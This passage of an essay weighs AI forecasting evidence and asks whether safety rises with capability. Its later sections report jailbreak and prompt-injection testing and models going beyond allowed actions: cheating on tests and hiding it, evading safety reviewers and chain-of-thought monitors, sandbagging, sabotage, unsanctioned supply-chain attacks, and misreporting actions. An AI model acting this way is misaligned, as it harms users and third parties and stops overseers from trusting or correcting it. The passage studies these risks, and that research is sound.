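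At the other end of the scale, the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. METR's January note points out that all of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace an employee who talks to a manager every week, or that it can replace one who gets no guidance for three years. METR's tasks could not distinguish between the two.

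Growth may not stay exponential. An AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential to reach that point. Small changes in the doubling time then matter a great deal. Suppose a 320-minute horizon takes 131 days to double. If every later doubling also takes 131 days, the horizon reaches about 5,500 hours in 3.6 years. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it reaches about 820 hours in that time. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite at 3.6 years. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about doubling times moves the arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

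The remaining assumption is that the tests resemble the work people care about. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. A biased sample would distort the horizons more than the trend. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because METR has timed so few long tasks.

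Kwa and colleagues had already examined the first complaint by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, scarce resources and the need to coordinate with others. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by about eight percentage points. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This is good evidence that moderate messiness lowers performance without slowing progress, but it doesn't cover work as messy as research.

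Better evidence now comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can handle, and that the gap is growing.

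Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's four success rates, with each task placed in the middle of its range, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The March figure is about a fourteenth of METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so Naam is right about the level. Some of that gap may arise because the estimates time different people. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors five real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own researchers, familiarity with the work could account for much of the difference.

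The check's results on growth are mixed. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's three trends. The 80% horizon implied by the same numbers rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16, which fits Naam's claim of a growing gap. However, these 80% estimates are far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported.

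## How well extrapolation has predicted AI progress

AI's measured trends cover only a few years, so they offer few chances to test extrapolation. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on other technologies, whose records go back decades. For each year, they made a forecast using only the data available by then and compared it with what happened.

### Fifty-three falling prices

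They started with the yearly costs of 66 products and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, among them transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. Their model takes the logarithm of the cost, y, and assumes that it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock. Statisticians call this a *random walk with drift*. With an ordinary trend line, such as METR's, the forecaster expects the year after a bad one to be back on the line. In a random walk, each shock is permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate of change in recent years.

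Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks pile up, and also because the forecaster has only an estimate of μ and repeats any mistake in it every year. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ comes from the shocks and τ²/m from the mistake in the rate. With five past changes, the typical error is about three times as large at five years as at one year, and about nine times as large at 20 years. Using 16 past changes instead of five cuts the 20-year error by a third.

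Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past changes and made up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once the model allowed for these runs, it matched the errors well. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

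The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, and a forecasting model based on 33 years of data predicted a further fall of about 80% between 2013 and 2030. The model still gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

AI should be harder to forecast than solar power, because the technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic. A typical yearly shock moved the price of solar panels by about 15%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57% in an average year, but a typical shock multiplied or divided it by 2.3. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days is growing much faster than any technology in the set improved. If the same relation between the speed of improvement and the size of shocks holds for AI, which nobody has tested, even a one-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of four or five.

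The test was also kinder than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to choose which technologies to keep, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they dropped. Forecasters in the early years of nuclear power couldn't have known to leave it out. (For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.)

### The plateau that didn't come

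The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to METR's data in February 2026 was a prediction that the exponential would fail. Ge and colleagues used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a single logistic curve, with its inflection point in June 2025, and also a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and data, and "reasoning" is what it gains from being trained to work step by step. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

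The single S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. A 10% miss is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon but under a second on a horizon of a few seconds, so fitting the early models well barely lowers the exponential's average squared error.

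Another of their results confirms that the scores are misleading. When they replaced the S-curves in the two-part model with exponentials, the model's error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's line. METR's line is a special case of that model, with γ₂ set to zero, so a fit chosen to minimize this error could hardly have done worse than the line. They also scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. Only eight of the 15 models came out in or after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and all of them came out before the date when the reasoning curve was supposed to bend.

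Later models are a better test of the S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. On METR's enlarged task set, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer, the ceiling becomes about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, though the low end of METR's interval is about five. METR updated its chart in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks again, but for the S-curve to hold, that change would have to explain a nearly sixfold difference between the seven-hour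 ceiling and a working week.

The two-part model has also done badly, though its error is smaller. The reasoning term can at most double after its inflection point in June 2026, and base ability should have little growth left. METR's old trend line gives a horizon of about seven hours for mid-2026, so the two-part curve should level off near 14 hours, or about 21 hours on the enlarged task set, which is roughly half a working week.

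Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived, so a supporter could defend the prediction by saying that one did. That defence needs some way to recognise a breakthrough other than by the trend continuing. It is also harder to make because Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves multiply together and flatten one after another, the growth rate falls as each one flattens, whereas the measured growth rate rose.

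### The exponentials were too slow as well

METR's long-run trend also underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. The 212-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published the next month implied a best horizon of about three hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The three-month doubling time from 2024 models alone, which they had set aside, would have predicted about 15 hours.

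The same thing happened in 2026. METR's three January trend lines, extended from Claude Opus 4.5 to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, give horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If METR's later correction lowered the starting figure by the full 20%, the lines give about 12, 19 and 39 hours. The reported horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is closest to the fastest line, which uses only models since 2024.

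Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that forecasts improved as they used more history. More history helps when the underlying rate of progress is stable, but in AI the rate seems to have changed around 2024. Still, the short trend's two successes should count as one, because both depend on the same speed-up. Extrapolating from only the last few data points can also mislead, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026.

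It is also unclear which period of growth was normal. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned in its study of Anthropic that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the recent acceleration is a recovery. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

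The resources that go into AI have grown more steadily than its abilities. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms need only a third as much for the same result. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, rather than three. That would double the yearly multiplier, making effective computing power 32 times larger after five years than the first estimate implies. They warn that when errors grow this fast, even the median forecast may be of little use for decisions. Forecasters must also predict what the extra computing power will enable a model to do, which is harder.

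### How the forecasters did

People who forecast AI can use more than a trend line, but recently most of their checkable predictions about test scores have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). In late 2025 it asked for the best score any model would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

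A commenter on the post points out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such models would do so is about 18%. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But in an earlier study by the institute, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three larger tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

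In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes.

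The panel could have made a better forecast by extrapolating from METR's data. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's trend since 2019 gives 3.7 hours by the end of December, the trend since 2023 gives 5.8, and the trend since 2024 gives 11. The panel's medians are close to the slowest of these, which had already underestimated progress once. The panel also gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, AI may have reached eight hours in 2026.

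Ajeya Cotra's January forecast did better. Her median was 24 hours at 50% success, and the reported result of a working week is near the top of the range she gave.

Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected much. METR then found Anthropic improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Some Anthropic staff may have overestimated the speed-up. In informal polls, they guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very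 weak evidence.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been too slow in some respects and too fast in others. It describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. Mowshowitz judges the acceleration at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, however, finds that between June and October 2026 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly than the scenario predicts. Both can be right, because Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, which can speed up their work a great deal without being able to finish long tasks alone. The forecasters at AI Futures have since moved their dates slightly earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that their original model relied on METR's horizons to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The revised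 model also considers revenue and the productivity people gain from AI.

The table shows how the main forecasts compare with what has happened so far, including the promises about self-driving cars.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, from February 2025 | 3-hour horizon a year later | 12 hours | Too slow |
| Single S-curve, February 2026 | Ceiling of about 7 hours | About 40 hours | Too slow |
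| Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Too slow, but near the edge of her range |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can do | Much slower growth on OpenAI's real tasks | Too fast |
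| Self-driving promises, 2015 to 2019 | Millions of driverless cars by about 2020 | Taxi services in some cities | Too fast |

The forecasts that underestimated progress were about tests that a computer can score, and those that overestimated it were about work in real settings. But the table somewhat exaggerates how often forecasters underestimate progress. A forecast of the best score in 2026 can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, perhaps in January, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. Any count made before the deadlines will therefore include a larger share of the forecasts that were too low than of those that were too high.

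Nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, but the predicted dates have moved a long way, mostly earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median date in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Some forecasters have moved their dates later.

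If forecasters used all the available evidence, their revisions would be hard to predict, and they would move their dates later about as often as earlier. A long run of revisions to earlier dates suggests that they were too cautious at first, though they may now be overreacting. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

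### From one field to another

Most of these forecasts concern software, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other fields follow the same trend. METR used nine existing tests and ran almost no new experiments. It estimated how long each task would take a person, then calculated which time horizon would produce each model's published score.

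| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

The horizons in the first two rows were very different but grew at similar rates, while the driving horizon grew much more slowly. Over two years, a software horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while a driving horizon that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. Anyone who had applied the software trend to Tesla's cars would have overestimated two years of progress by a factor of 28.

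Time horizons don't work at all in some fields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend suggests its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video isn't necessarily hard, since the answer may depend on a few moments. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason.

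The data behind the other rows are weak. For mathematics, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems. For one programming test, he based the times on how long similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews. Most of the tests had only an overall published score for each model, so METR had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. The horizon for computer use may also reflect clumsy tools, since more than 75% of the failures sampled in one test involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

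The Tesla figure comes from a website that collects drivers' records of how far the car goes before they have to take over. METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the average time between takeovers. That chance is one half when t is 0.69 × M, so a car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers has a 69-minute horizon. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. If they start using it in harder conditions as it improves, measured progress will be slower than real progress.

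METR thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but lacked the data to measure it. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's product up to 2025 and is a poor basis for forecasting driverless taxis.

METR also acknowledged that researchers' preference for promising tests may have made progress look faster than it is. The tests barely cover management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

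More recent evidence concerns work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It adds that progress in coding may not carry over to such work, because much of that progress came from training in which a computer checks each answer. This is hard to do when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. All six fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. These results show how good the models are now, but measuring how quickly they are improving will take repeated tests.

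Even within software, the forecast depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The predicted horizon for 90% success on the same tasks is only hours or days.

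## Whether safety improves as capability does

Redwood forecasts a model that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take years, but 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. Such a model could do very hard work, but nobody could safely leave it to do that work alone. People who expect safety to improve with capability may mean that more capable models fail less often, follow instructions better, or do less harm overall, and any of these can be true without the others.

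Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle refunds, then replaces it with a more capable one. The new agent may get fewer refunds wrong but skip the manager's approval that its instructions require, because asking slows it down. Or it may follow every instruction, including those of a thief who has stolen a customer's password. Total harm also depends on how many cases the agent handles. If the old agent caused harm in one case in 100 and handled 1,000 cases a week, it caused harm ten times a week. If the new one causes harm in only one case in 1,000, the airline may trust it with 20,000 cases a week, which would raise the weekly total to 20. The airline could also reduce the harm without improving the agent, by capping each refund at $200.

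### From half the time to almost always

METR's time-horizon formula can also give the length of task at which a model should reach a higher success rate:

t = h / odds^(0.693/β),

where h is the 50% horizon, β is the slope of the fitted curve, and the odds of success are 4 for an 80% success rate and 999 for 99.9%. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. A slope of 0.6 is typical of METR's models. Claude Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon was only about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.4.

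| Success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 90% | 76 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 4.8 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, did a similar calculation for the best models of early 2025, which had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success. The calculated horizon at 99% success was less than a minute.

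The bottom row extrapolates the curve far beyond the data and isn't a measurement. METR runs each model six times on each task, or roughly a thousand runs. Being 95% sure that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time. Broken tasks would also matter much more at such high success rates. If one task in 100 had a scorer that rejected every answer, a perfect model would appear to succeed 99% of the time.

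The calculation also assumes that models fail because of a task's length. A rare failure may have another cause, such as two files with similar names, that is just as likely in a one-minute task as in a long one. Average success therefore can't show that failures are rare, because two models could have identical curves between 20% and 80% success while one fails at one easy task in 100 and the other at one in 100,000.

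METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. If the 99.9% horizon is now 20 seconds and doubles every 131 days, it will reach 16 hours in about four years. If it is now 0.4 seconds and grows at the same rate, it will take about six years. More capable models could therefore fail less often every year and still be unfit for some jobs for a long time.

Many jobs don't need 99.9% reliability. Ho thinks real tasks often require 95% or more but admits he doesn't know the right figure in general. He also notes that the people METR timed succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks. But many of them lacked the expertise or gave up out of boredom, and METR's pay scheme encouraged some to move on quickly, so their failures are a poor standard for judging a machine.

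### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability instead of extrapolating it. They gave two sets of tasks to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline customer service agent, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

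Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the data format to see whether the agent could still do the work. Afterwards they asked it how confident it was. They calculated 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from the results.

Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on other attempts. For example, an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but will succeed in all five only a third of the time. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

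Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Stated confidence became more accurate, so when recent models report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But they were not always better at telling their successes from their failures, and on GAIA some of the newest were worse. An airline needs both abilities, because an agent that gets 90% of refunds right and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which refunds to check.

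The newest models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

These results don't refute the claim that more capable models fail less often, because the study was designed to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If its successor succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the failure rate drops from 100% to 10%, but the consistency score also drops, to 0.64. The study does show that the remaining failures are still hard to predict, and an airline can't send the difficult cases to a person if it doesn't know which ones they are. The evidence is limited to two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the rule violations.

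Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on how independently it works. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right can save time if a person checks each one, but working alone it would give one customer in ten the wrong result.

### When a safety score measures capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared the results of many safety tests with the general capabilities of dozens of models, and found that many of the scores closely tracked both capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to.

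On a safety test for false medical advice, a model that learns more medicine will score higher even if it remains just as willing to mislead people. This is another example of Mitchell's "wishful mnemonics," because the test's name suggests a quality that the score may not measure.

The correlation can reflect a real improvement in safety. Patients benefit from better medical advice whether it comes from safety research or from a larger model. But it would be a mistake to use the score as evidence of a different quality, such as whether the model will stay within its instructions. *Safetywashing* proposes that researchers define AI safety as a set of goals measurably separate from general gains in capability. That is a sensible way to decide which research needs extra support, but a hospital choosing a model would still care about all the harm it might do.

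The paper is now two years old, and later tests of agents have had more mixed results. In the reliability study, larger models were generally safer, more robust and better calibrated, but often less consistent. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

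### Safeguards and the people who attack them

AISI has also tested *safeguards*, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to block them. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

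That is progress, but the testers found a way around the safeguards of every system. Several hours is not long for a determined attacker, who can reuse or share the method once it works. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reports that protection varied widely between systems. This suggests that safeguards depend partly on how much work a developer puts into them, and don't automatically improve as models become more capable.

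OpenAI put a lot of work into GPT-6 Astra's resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the security company Gray Swan that allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario. Attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts matter because a defence that stops 99% of independent attacks still has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts.

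In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, and adjusted what the model would refuse. He thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

### OpenAI's case that Astra is safer

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Sol and better *aligned*, meaning it acts more as people intend. Its system card supports this with tests in which agents had opportunities to do something harmful or forbidden.

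| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules about when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or a blocked action | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

The harmful outcomes in office work included unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data. Rules about when to ask the user cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra's. Without the rules, Sol caused harm more than five times as often as Astra. With the rules, which users get by default, it did so less than three times as often. Much of the improvement was therefore also available to Sol, the older model, through better instructions.

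OpenAI wrote the tests involving warnings and the safety reviewer after Astra's training had finished, so Astra couldn't have been trained on them. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, although it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. The simulations are better evidence than a set of traps because the tasks came from ordinary work, but OpenAI's engineers may use the model differently from its customers.

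The company revised the system card six days after publication to emphasise that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. Monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and look for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this text better than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI has seen this mostly when it instructs the model to hide its behaviour. Still, if a future model misbehaved on its own, OpenAI would have less chance of noticing.

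### Evidence that newer models can be worse

AISI found nearly the opposite when it gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity challenges. It tested whether they would, without being asked, carry out a *supply-chain attack*, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then gave clearer instructions that named the local systems the agent could target and ruled out everything else, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

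These percentages reflect both willingness and skill. If two models each tried an attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeded in 15% of its attempts and the other in 75%, they would complete attacks in 6% and 30% of runs. The more skilled model would do five times as much damage while being equally willing. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) separates the stages of an attack and finds that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the others, so greater skill may not be the whole explanation. But the early stages also take skill, as some runs got stuck on creating a fake identity until their budget ran out.

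Some behaviour had also worsened in the earlier step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI found had a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic rated the risk from one of its own models "very low" and the risk from a later one "low", though ratings in words can't show how large the change was.

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also described its actions less accurately. OpenAI decided not to release it.

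In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company has to keep a model within its authority without making it "lazy", or prone to giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, which suggests one way progress can make a model less obedient. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may also teach it to get past those that people put there on purpose, such as a request for a password.

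The trade-off can't be absolute, because in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra both achieved more than Sol and respected more restrictions. But progress doesn't guarantee improvement in both capability and safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The newer model did about as well on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because models face harder situations as they improve and the tests become more misleading. He may be right, but similar scores alone don't show whether OpenAI is losing ground or standing still.

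### How far test conditions explain the results

A defender of the newer models could reply that AISI's simulations are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of attack and nobody was supervising the agents. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. A human supervisor might have refused, but Astra received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

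These points are good reasons not to expect supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of real jobs. They are weaker as an explanation of why Astra did worse than Sol, since OpenAI also ran its own restriction tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra did better than Sol on those tests.

AISI regards *simulation awareness* as the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects it is being checked. The same doubt applies to the tests in which Astra did well, and is growing because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

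The two sets of results could both be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face break-in and planted two forbidden targets close to the assigned task. Astra passed, while Sol often failed. AISI simulated a much larger world, with developers to deceive and public code to alter. Although both tests involved hacking, Astra was safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in AISI's. A buyer therefore can't rely on a general statement that the new model is better aligned, and needs results from work like the buyer's own.

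Even a perfectly obedient model could increase total harm if attackers gained access to it. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Because AISI had told the models to attack the network, the result measures what they could do for an attacker and doesn't test whether they would disobey.

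Here too the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security staff responded to the attacks, and an error in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he called it a significant step up and told British organisations to review their risks.

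Restricting access and adding safeguards can keep total harm down as models become more dangerous, but the safeguards have to improve at least as fast. Astra's rate of completed attacks in AISI's supply-chain test was 4.6 times Sol's. If safeguards had stopped 95% of Sol's attacks, they would need to stop about 99% of Astra's to keep the rate of successful attacks the same, and more if customers gave Astra more work. Safeguards also have to act quickly. When a model got past OpenAI's network barriers in September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

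## Whether better sensing makes the whole system safe

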